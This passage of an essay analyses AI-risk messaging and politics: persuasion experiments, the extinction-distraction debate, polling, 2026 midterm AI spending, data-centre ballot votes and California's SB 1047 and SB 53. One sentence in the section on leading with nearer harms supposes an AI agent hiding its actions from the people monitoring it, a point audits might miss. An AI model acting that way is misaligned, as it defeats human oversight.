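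Many people outside that audience already find extinction plausible. Wilson, on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a YouGov poll in which 17% of people thought AI was very likely to lead to human extinction and another 27% thought it somewhat likely. The harder task for campaigners may be to turn these people's belief into worry or action.

How vividly a writer describes a danger may matter as much as which danger they choose. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about AI risk. Every story raised concern, but stories with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than those with statistics. Participants also rated the victim stories as more vivid, which statistically explained the difference in concern. Extinction is hard to write about this way because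 it would have eight billion victims, but a writer can still focus on one person.

Trippenbach and colleagues, by contrast, found that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation, and that emotional storytelling did worse than plain statements about risks to jobs and children. Both results can be right, because the story experiment measured concern, while the ranking was based on what would make people act. A story that upsets readers may leave them with no idea what to do.

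### A real example in place of famous names

Engagious ran its focus groups in two rounds, with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants in such tests turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. In late July 2026, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

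For the August round, Engagious replaced the three names with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. They found ideas that earlier groups had dismissed as conjecture plausible, and several mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

Unlike the earlier script, the August one also admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI hadn't believed about themselves. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their dial scores, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the break-in. Still, the finding suggests that incidents may not persuade people unaided. Three or four weeks after OpenAI's confession, most of these people had missed the story, and it affected them only when someone explained it.

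### What gets a legislator's attention

Experiments on the public can't show what persuades officials. To study officials directly, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. According to The Living Library, the stories included the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error and America's growing competition with China. The researchers then counted who clicked on links or registered for and attended a webinar.

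Compared with a plain email, expert information raised engagement from offices by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Offices were also equally interested whether the email stressed ethics or economic competition. This is good evidence that a campaigner needn't choose between a story and a briefing paper. But the researchers measured clicks rather than votes, and none of the stories was about losing control of AI.

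Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied whether Congress follows the public's lead. He compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. When the public talked more about AI in general or about its economic side, members later did so too, but they did not follow the public on ethics.

The economic messages in Schiff's study were about innovation, productivity and growth, which legislators already like to discuss, so the study supports campaigns about jobs less than it first appears to. Schiff also cautions that his method can only suggest causes, and the data predate ChatGPT.

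### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do harm even when they persuade people. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already posed risks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that the dramatic idea takes the focus off things that matter now. Timnit Gebru, who studies harms from AI, saw it as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

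1. Talk of extinction attracts attention from the public, officials and funders.
2. Attention is limited, so present harms such as biased software and misinformation get less of it.
3. Officials and funders do less about problems that get less attention.
4. Talk of extinction therefore makes policy on present harms worse.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second step on the public. Their three experiments had a total of 10,800 participants, mostly Americans. Some read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

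The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest that existential headlines distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the likelihood that some results would look significant by luck. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, the estimate was slightly positive and statistically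 indistinguishable from zero. Reading a few headlines once is therefore unlikely to have a large distraction effect, though years of news coverage might have a larger one.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) dispute the other steps. They attribute the boom in AI investment to ChatGPT rather than to talk of doom, and point out that executives dominated policy debates in other industries without such talk. They note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar harms but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

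California's example shows that present harms were still on the agenda, but it doesn't show how many more bills would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. The governor also signed a law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, the following year. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, a rule that makes developers remove biased material from training data may do little about loss of control.

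Philosophers have also questioned the contrast between speculative and real dangers. *Big bang, low bar* replies to the *Nature* editorial with a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster would be, the lower its probability must be before we can safely ignore it. Calling extinction speculative therefore doesn't settle whether it deserves attention. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. If misinformation destroys trust in public health agencies, for example, a country may respond more slowly to a pandemic.

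These replies show that someone can consistently care about both kinds of harm, but legislative committees still have limited time for hearings, and a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both problems. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that her experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

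Researchers could adapt the Schiffs' method to test whether warnings about extinction make legislators less interested in problems like biased software. They could send some legislative offices a briefing on extinction and others nothing, then invite all of them to a webinar on biased software. A lower sign-up rate among the briefed offices would give the critics evidence for their claim, which they now lack.

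### How a financial interest changes credibility

People judge a warning partly by whether the speaker would have given it even if the danger weren't serious. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She thinks a chief executive has an 80% chance of warning the public if the danger is serious and a 40% chance if it isn't, since warnings also advertise a powerful product. When he warns the public, her estimate should rise to about 18%.

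Suppose a researcher resigns and gives the same warning. Few researchers do this, so the listener puts the chance of it at 10% even if the danger is serious. Resigning means giving up a job, so she puts the chance at only 1% if the danger isn't serious. Her estimate of the probability that the danger is serious should then rise to about 53%. A warning is persuasive when the speaker would be much less likely to give it if it were false.

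Listeners also disagree about whether a warning serves the speaker's interests. Someone who suspects a sales pitch will discount Altman's warnings, while someone who remembers tobacco companies denying that cigarettes were dangerous may find it striking that an executive admits to any danger. This could be why liberals and conservatives reacted differently in the July focus groups, although conservatives may simply have disliked the three men.

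Legislators seem to discount advice from people with a stake in the outcome. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two US state legislatures. Policy expertise from the lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators' positions, but the same expertise from a legislative staff member did. The experiments were not about AI, and legislators may trust staff because they know them rather than because staff have no stake. Still, an AI company that wants to warn legislators might persuade them more by helping legislative staff check its claims than by lobbying legislators directly.

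### Chief executives, scientists, staff and families

Chief executives get attention easily, but many people don't trust their companies. In Seismic's survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Many people also see AI as something the powerful impose on them. In *UK Compass*, a British study, a former teacher in Lancashire said AI is "for those people up there, it's not for us".

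Eminent scientists usually have less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the company freely. But scientists disagree in public, so an official who dislikes Hinton's warning can quote Yann LeCun, an equally eminent researcher who thinks it is misguided. Scientists' warnings have also had little visible effect on public interest in regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base when Hinton and others signed the May 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero.

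Dissenting employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo have inside knowledge and have made a personal sacrifice. The best evidence of their influence is the report that Jacob Coxon's resignation prompted senators to negotiate a bill. But this is only one case, and other alarming news that summer may also have influenced the senators. Companies can also dismiss former employees as disgruntled.

Religious leaders reach people who ignore both scientists and technology companies, and several signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. None of the experiments described here compared religious leaders with other messengers. The main reason to expect them to persuade people is older research on elections, which found that voters relied heavily on opinion leaders they knew in person. A pastor has no special knowledge of whether an AI system could escape its developer's control, but she may be more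 convincing on whether anyone has the right to take that risk.

Affected families have the strongest claim to speak about present harms. Participants in Seismic's focus groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, whose suicides the press linked to AI chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation", which had barely moved for years, rose in August 2025 with coverage of Raine's death. His family was suing, so it had a financial interest, but few people would suspect grieving parents of inventing a danger for money. However, a parent's testimony is much less useful to a legislator on loss of control than on how a chatbot should talk to a suicidal teenager.

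### Leading with extinction or with nearer harms

Campaigners who want to lead with near-term harms argue that a message has to hold people's attention before it can persuade them. Trippenbach and colleagues think that anger over chatbots and lost jobs can produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as laws on safety testing before release, independent audits, liability, transparency and whistleblower protection. They also think different worries about AI can merge into one demand for regulation, as worries about air quality and biodiversity merged into environmental policy.

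They admit that such a campaign may instead end in age limits or parental controls for chatbots, which do nothing about loss of control. Even an audit law may not address that risk. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't find out whether an AI agent hides its actions from the people monitoring it, and pre-release tests don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

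People who prefer to lead with extinction, such as Alfour and Soares, can reply that an official who understands the danger will notice these gaps. They can also appeal to honesty, since an audience may feel deceived if it learns that a campaigner who talks only about jobs mainly fears extinction.

The dispute depends partly on how many people a message moves to act and how many of them ask for something that would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Nobody has measured the two together. Suppose an extinction message leads 2 people in 100 to contact a legislator, and both ask for limits on the most powerful models. A message about jobs leads 10 in 100 to contact one. The jobs message does more to reduce the risk of losing control only if more than 2 of those 10 also ask for something that would reduce it. Existing experiments provide some evidence about how many people act, but very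 little about what they then ask for.

Campaigners can also combine the two approaches. Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then telling the Hugging Face story, describing possible catastrophes, and finally proposing specific rules. Conservatives who heard the whole sequence grudgingly accepted regulation, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that rules would bind America but not China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is far more ambitious than parental controls.

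The right order may also depend on the audience. A voter can support incident reporting because she is angry about a chatbot, and her support counts as much as anyone's. But the person who drafts the clause covering models a company never releases needs to understand why those models could be dangerous.

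## Public concern, votes and money

In July 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, had YouGov poll 1,001 American voters. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% wanted AI development to slow down and 8% wanted it to speed up. Fifty-six percent supported a federal agency to regulate AI, and 14% opposed one. Majorities of voters in both parties wanted federal rules, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI.

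### Opinion and salience

Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote or act, as distinct from their opinion of it. A politician who wants to keep her seat has to care about opinions that change votes, and can often ignore the rest.

Suppose 670 of the 1,000 voters in a district are worried about AI and want stricter rules, but only 30 would change their vote over it. The other 640 vote for other reasons, such as the cost of living or party loyalty. If nobody mentioned AI, a candidate who opposes the rules would beat one who supports them by 510 votes to 490. Once AI becomes an issue, all 30 vote for the supporter. Half of them would have done so anyway, so she takes 15 votes from her opponent and wins by 505 to 495.

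In a safer district, the opponent of the rules starts with 600 votes. Even if all 30 voters who switch had been his, he would still win by 570 to 430. Companies that dislike the rules may also pay for advertisements about crime. If these win him another 40 voters, he comes out ahead in both districts, although two-thirds of the people he represents want the rules.

A majority can also agree that someone should act on AI but disagree about who. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 poll favoured a careful approach to AI, but they split almost evenly over whether the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee it. Many people also have goals that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought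 the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Senators could cite that poll to support or oppose a safety bill.

### Small groups with large stakes

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often beat much larger ones in politics. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 200 million adults. The public would gain $2 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. But a company that can cut the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points saves $10 million on average, so it can sensibly spend millions on lobbyists. No citizen would sensibly spend more than $10. Each citizen can also leave the work to others, because she benefits from the rule whether or not she helped win it.

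The companies in this example have an advantage because their interest is concentrated, while the public's is diffuse. American institutions add to that advantage, since a bill has to pass both the House and the Senate and then avoid a presidential veto. NDTV Profit pointed out after the midterms that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill much more easily than supporters can pass it.

In 2026, Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, outspent Leading the Future, which wants lighter ones, even though Olson's theory implies that the public's side will be short of money. A few rich donors who care strongly about an issue can pay on behalf of millions who care a little. But these donors may not want quite what the public wants, especially if they are AI companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated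 with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections.

Salience also changes over time. In 1972 another economist, Anthony Downs, described what he called the issue-attention cycle. For years, only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which enthusiastically demands a solution. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. They lose interest, and attention moves to another issue. But agencies that governments set up while enthusiasm was high often survive, so brief attention can have lasting effects.

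AI has followed the first half of this cycle, but it may not follow the rest. Downs expected attention to fade when a problem doesn't hurt most people day to day. Most people pay for electricity every month, but few have ever lost control of a powerful AI system, so anger about data centres may outlast fear of losing control. But AI keeps changing, and each new model or accident could alarm people again.

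### Unease and the fear of losing control

General unease about AI was growing before the summer of 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll published that March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, as The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported. People tend to be more pessimistic about society than about themselves. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

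Poll results depend heavily on the answers offered. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between two descriptions of AI, reprinted in BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). 49% picked "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use for good, and 49% picked the one in which AI "threatens to harm humans and society". Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people, "Which of the following describes how you feel about advances in artificial intelligence (AI)?" Respondents could tick several answers, and 54% ticked "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Someone who double-checks a chatbot's answers might tick "cautious" without wanting any new law.

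Estimates of how many people fear losing control vary even more:

- In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).
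- In the CBS News poll, which YouGov conducted on 16–18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.
- In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

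It is easy to agree that human control is important, and about as many people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect the workforce. The extinction question sets a higher bar, because respondents have to think the risk is high, not just real. In the 2023 YouGov poll, three in four voters said AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The fall from three-quarters to one-third doesn't show that people have become less worried, since many may think extinction is possible but unlikely.

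People in other countries want rules too, but differ in how much they trust governments to write them. In a KPMG study of 17 countries published in February 2023, 71% of people thought AI regulation was necessary. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI ranged from 45% in Britain and 49% in the United States to 70% in India and 86% in China.

In some countries, politicians may lead voters on technical subjects rather than follow them. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians only 14. The paper also cites older research in which Swedish voters followed their parties on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s. Sweden's parliament said fairly little about AI, yet Swedes were soon to get a detailed AI law from the European Union. A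 country can therefore get AI rules without an election campaign about them, at least where a body other than its parliament can legislate.

### How much AI mattered in the midterms

The November 2026 elections were the first large test of whether Americans' concern about AI would affect their votes. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it. The share was lower in the three states the Cato Institute listed, at 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi.

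Polls on how much AI matters to voters gave very different results. The exit-poll figures below come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, and Cato cites the Gallup and Siena polls. The others are from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

| Respondents | What the pollster asked | Result |
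|---|---|---|
| Voters, NBC exit poll, November | How big a factor AI and data centres were in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Registered voters, Pew, early October | Whether AI was "very important" to their vote | 44%, 11th of 16 issues |
| Registered voters, Gallup, October | How important each of 11 issues was to their vote | AI and data centres came 10th |
| Voters, New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in their vote for Congress | Under 1% named AI and data centres |
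| Senior congressional staff, Punchbowl, April | The three issues that would matter most to voters | 6% named AI and data centres |

These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. Someone who cared about prices, corruption and AI could be among the 56% in the exit poll but not the 1% in the Siena poll. But the race in the example of 1,000 voters was decided by how many people chose a different candidate because of AI. None of these questions measures that number, which could be tiny or quite large.

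Some evidence suggests that concern about AI and data centres had little effect on many people's votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Voters who called AI and data centres crucial or major issues were more likely to back Democrats, but they may have been Democrats already. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that Gallup's Democratic respondents tended to rate issues in general as more important than Republicans did.

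### Votes on data centres

Voters could act on AI more directly in local votes on data centres, where they could express a view without giving up a favourite candidate. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict data centres, of which 40 passed. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. NDTV Profit instead counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions, and reports put the number of states involved at 10 or 13.

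The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, and some passed easily. In Alhambra, California, 82% of voters endorsed a ban, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Without it, 19 of 20 passed, so the result doesn't depend on Ohio, but the votes covered much less of the country than you might assume from the total. They also took place only where someone had put the question on the ballot, and opposition was probably stronger there than in most places. National polls are better evidence that the opposition is widespread. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Pew found that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8% like them for it.

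That makes data centres a much clearer issue for politicians than AI safety. Voters know where the building would go and whether their mayor approved it, but they can't easily tell whether their senator has done anything to keep AI systems under control.

### Safe seats and win rates

By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Two of its races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published those figures.

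Other totals are lower because they cover less. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites $79 million from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, while the two groups' own figures add up to about $117 million. The tracker covers only House and Senate races, but Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Florida's race for governor. The groups' totals may also include costs other than advertising for or against candidates.

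Leading the Future's win rate of 85% and Public First's of 59% could both have occurred even if the groups' money had no effect, because win rates also depend on which candidates a group backs. Some invented odds illustrate this. If a group backed 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and 8 in even races, an average of 42 of the 48 would win without help. Leading the Future's total was 41. If another group backed 5 safe candidates and 12 who each had a 45% chance, about 10 of the 17, or 59%, would win without help.

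Sledge analysed federal election records in late October and found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was and were avoiding races where their support might hurt the candidate. That is plausible, since Leading the Future lost the competitive general-election race on which it spent the most. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

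But a group can also back candidates who are likely to win anyway, to gain access to them afterwards. A few friendly legislators may be enough to hold up a bill. Candidates don't always adopt their backers' positions, though. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's biggest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". Byron Donalds, whom the group backed for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

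A better test of the money's effect would compare the result of each candidate the groups supported with those of similar candidates whom neither group supported. This would still be difficult, because the groups choose candidates partly by how well they expect them to do.

### The Alex Bores primary

The fight over Alex Bores was by far the most expensive of these contests. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. According to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, he and the California state senator Scott Wiener announced campaigns for the US House in the same week, more than a year before the midterms. Bores ran for New York's 12th District, the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. The district is heavily Democratic, so the real contest was the party's primary in June 2026.

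Leading the Future made Bores its main target. Its approach resembled that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. Such a group hopes that defeating one legislator will persuade others to drop their own bills, which would justify the expense.

Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. These figures add up to $23.1 million, but Sledge's total for both groups is $21.3 million. He used federal records of spending for or against the candidate, while Public First's figure may come from the group itself and include other costs. By either total, this primary accounted for a large share of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries, and they spent more supporting Bores than opposing him.

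He came second to Micah Lasher. That was a victory for Leading the Future only in a narrow sense, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on data centres, as Stan and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) report. Voters who cared about AI rules could expect much the same votes in Congress from either man. The result is therefore little evidence of whether supporting such rules loses a candidate votes.

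The attack may even have helped Bores at first. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Encode campaigns for AI safety rules, so Calvin had reason to want the attack to look like a mistake. Bores's support could also have grown because Public First spent $15 million on him, or because voters got to know him during the campaign. He might have done better or worse without either group's involvement.

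Leading the Future mostly fared badly afterwards. NDTV Profit reports that its prominent role in the race mobilised AI safety advocates. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October. The group also did not receive the second $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

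It is harder to judge whether the attack deterred other politicians. Lasher's platform and Wiener's victory in November show that candidates could still campaign on AI safety and win. But a legislator who is scared out of writing a bill leaves no record of it, so the public evidence probably understates any deterrent effect.

### What people were voting about

Democratic victories and votes against data centres could reflect at least five different concerns, and only one of them is AI safety.

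Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission in 2025 after attacking rises in power bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) explains that data centres were only one cause of rising bills across the country, along with grid repairs and protection against storms and wildfires, so voters who blamed data centres for their bills may have been at most partly right. Between January and October 2026, a period in which the United States began a military conflict with Iran, the share of Americans who were very concerned about gas and energy prices rose from 43% to 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026).

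*Jobs.* Many people expect AI to take jobs, but in May 2026 only 1% of respondents told Gallup (2026) that unemployment or jobs was the most important problem facing the country, compared with 15% who named the cost of living. Concern about people being unable to find work rose later in the year, so the share naming jobs may have changed by November.

*Distrust of rich companies.* In a CBS News (2026) poll that May, 78% of adults thought AI companies were encouraging AI's use to "give themselves more power". This distrust can easily combine with fear of AI itself. In the speech after his decisive win, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their creations could cause extinction. Voters could cheer that line because they feared extinction or because they resented the rich.

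Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) found that in July, 42% of registered voters saw their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump and 22% saw it as a vote for him. After the election, CBS News called the result "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and emphasised the economy, but an investment analyst told Reuters that it looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

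Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led the work on broad state AI laws in California and Colorado, both won House seats. But both are Democrats, and it was a strong year for their party, so they might have won without their work on AI safety.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports the reasons people gave for opposing local data centres in an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults. The most common was the environment (28%), followed by quality of life, such as noise (15%), and a broad distrust of AI and its industry (13%). Another 10% mentioned utility costs. Distrust of the industry covers far more than fear of losing control of AI, so that fear can explain only a small part of the opposition.

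The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This counts against the view that a general swing towards the Democrats explains everything. But a single survey can't show whether opposition to data centres led people to vote Democratic, or whether people who had turned against Trump came to support both Democratic candidates and the party's position on data centres.

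Two races show how hard it is to separate the causes of a candidate's defeat. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted lost to Sherrod Brown after the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee wrote in a memo that data centres were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee had no reason to flatter opponents of data centres, so its memo is some of the best evidence that the issue lost a candidate votes. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott turned against data centres and promised to stop issuing permits, but lost anyway. Voters may have doubted his change of position because he had earlier called Texas the "epicenter of AI development", or a Republican may have struggled that year whatever he said about data centres.

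On balance, the economy and Trump explain most of the Democratic victory. Data centres probably added to it, particularly in Ohio. Fear of losing control of AI is common in opinion polls, but there is little evidence that it decided many votes.

### Popular anger and the wrong remedies

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht warns campaigners against making AI a bigger political issue. AI affects people through many indirect channels, so voters struggle to tell what it has caused. Once it is prominent, he expects them to blame it for unemployment and other problems it didn't cause. Politicians then attach AI to whatever they already campaign on. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporate power, came to advocate pausing AI, and Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, began criticizing AI labs. Support for a rule then depends on how people feel about prices or corporations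 rather than on whether the rule would work.

Leicht thinks this is most dangerous where a rule has to be precise, as he thinks it does in frontier safety. He believes most heavy-handed rules would push companies to use their best models internally, where the public has less influence over them. He therefore wants experts and companies to settle such rules quietly before voters take an interest. For issues that will become prominent anyway, such as lost jobs, he advises preparing good policies that politicians can adopt when they need them.

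The data-centre votes fit his warning well. A town that bans a data centre may protect its water supply, but the ban doesn't affect how carefully OpenAI monitors its agents. The developer can also build elsewhere. Cato, which opposes a national ban but would leave these decisions to local communities, notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A national ban might slow AI development by limiting computing power, but a few dozen local bans are unlikely to.

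Campaigners who welcome the anger can argue that quiet expert advice has already been tried. Voters in both parties wanted federal rules in 2023, when few of them treated AI as an election issue, and Congress passed none on frontier AI. Fear of voters may now succeed where briefings failed. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said after the midterms that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters on this issue than of pro-AI spending. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that the government should keep AI under human control, a demand that goes beyond zoning rules. If someone gives legislators a well-drafted safety bill, they can vote for it as easily as for a bad one to show those people that they have acted.

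Leicht partly agrees, because he thinks public anger is good at stopping things. He cites the defeats of federal attempts to block state AI laws. Musicians in Nashville and people who fear extinction opposed those attempts together, and didn't need to agree on what they wanted instead. He also thinks the threat of populist laws should persuade companies to compromise early. But that threat only works if companies believe voters might get angry, so the quiet negotiators he favours depend partly on the campaigners he criticises.

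His plan has another difficulty, which he says keeps him up at night. He suggests that political spending groups on both sides could coordinate to keep some AI issues out of campaigns for a while. He argues that elected officials deserve a chance to work out a policy, which voters can then judge. But the public has wanted slower development for years, and a voter could reasonably object if groups funded by AI companies and their investors decided when her representatives may discuss it.

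The disagreement is about what a politician does after she has given angry voters a data-centre ban. She may want to build on a popular issue by moving on to rules for the models themselves. Or the ban may be enough for her voters, who can see that the data centre was not built but cannot tell whether a company's newest model is safe.

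## When governments act and when they stall

Public support alone can't explain when governments act. Voters favoured AI rules throughout, but California's governor vetoed a bill on frontier models before the state enacted a weaker one the next year, and Congress still hasn't passed a law on them.

The best-known theory of when governments act comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He concluded that three things develop largely independently of one another, and he called them streams:

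- Problems: officials come to see some condition as a thing that government should fix.
- Proposals: specialists draft and revise solutions, often for years before anyone in power wants them.
- Politics: elections, the public mood and organised groups change what people in office are willing to do.

A policy window is a short period when the three streams come together. A disaster or an election can open one, and others open on schedule, as with the annual defence bill. A policy entrepreneur is someone who spends time, money or reputation on joining the streams. They keep a proposal ready, attach it to whatever problem worries people, and look for votes. Senator Kefauver did this in 1962, when the thalidomide disaster revived his stalled drug bill.

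Critics object that this model fits any outcome afterwards. If a bill passes, the window must have been open, and if it fails, one of the streams must have been missing. To avoid this, an observer has to measure each stream before the vote. She can use hearings and polls for the problem, a complete bill text for the proposal, and the public positions of people who can block the bill for the politics. Three results would then count against Kingdon:

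- A major law passes although people with the power to block it opposed it publicly and never changed their position.
- All three streams are in place for a whole legislative session and nothing passes.
- Governments mostly adopt ideas that nobody had drafted before the window opened.

### Two California bills, one year apart

California provides an unusually close comparison because state senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) and the bill text from the California Legislature describe the main duties in SB 1047, and the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) lists those in SB 53.

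| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and don't release it at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
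| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation | $1 million per violation |
| State oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | Yearly advice to legislators on updating the law |

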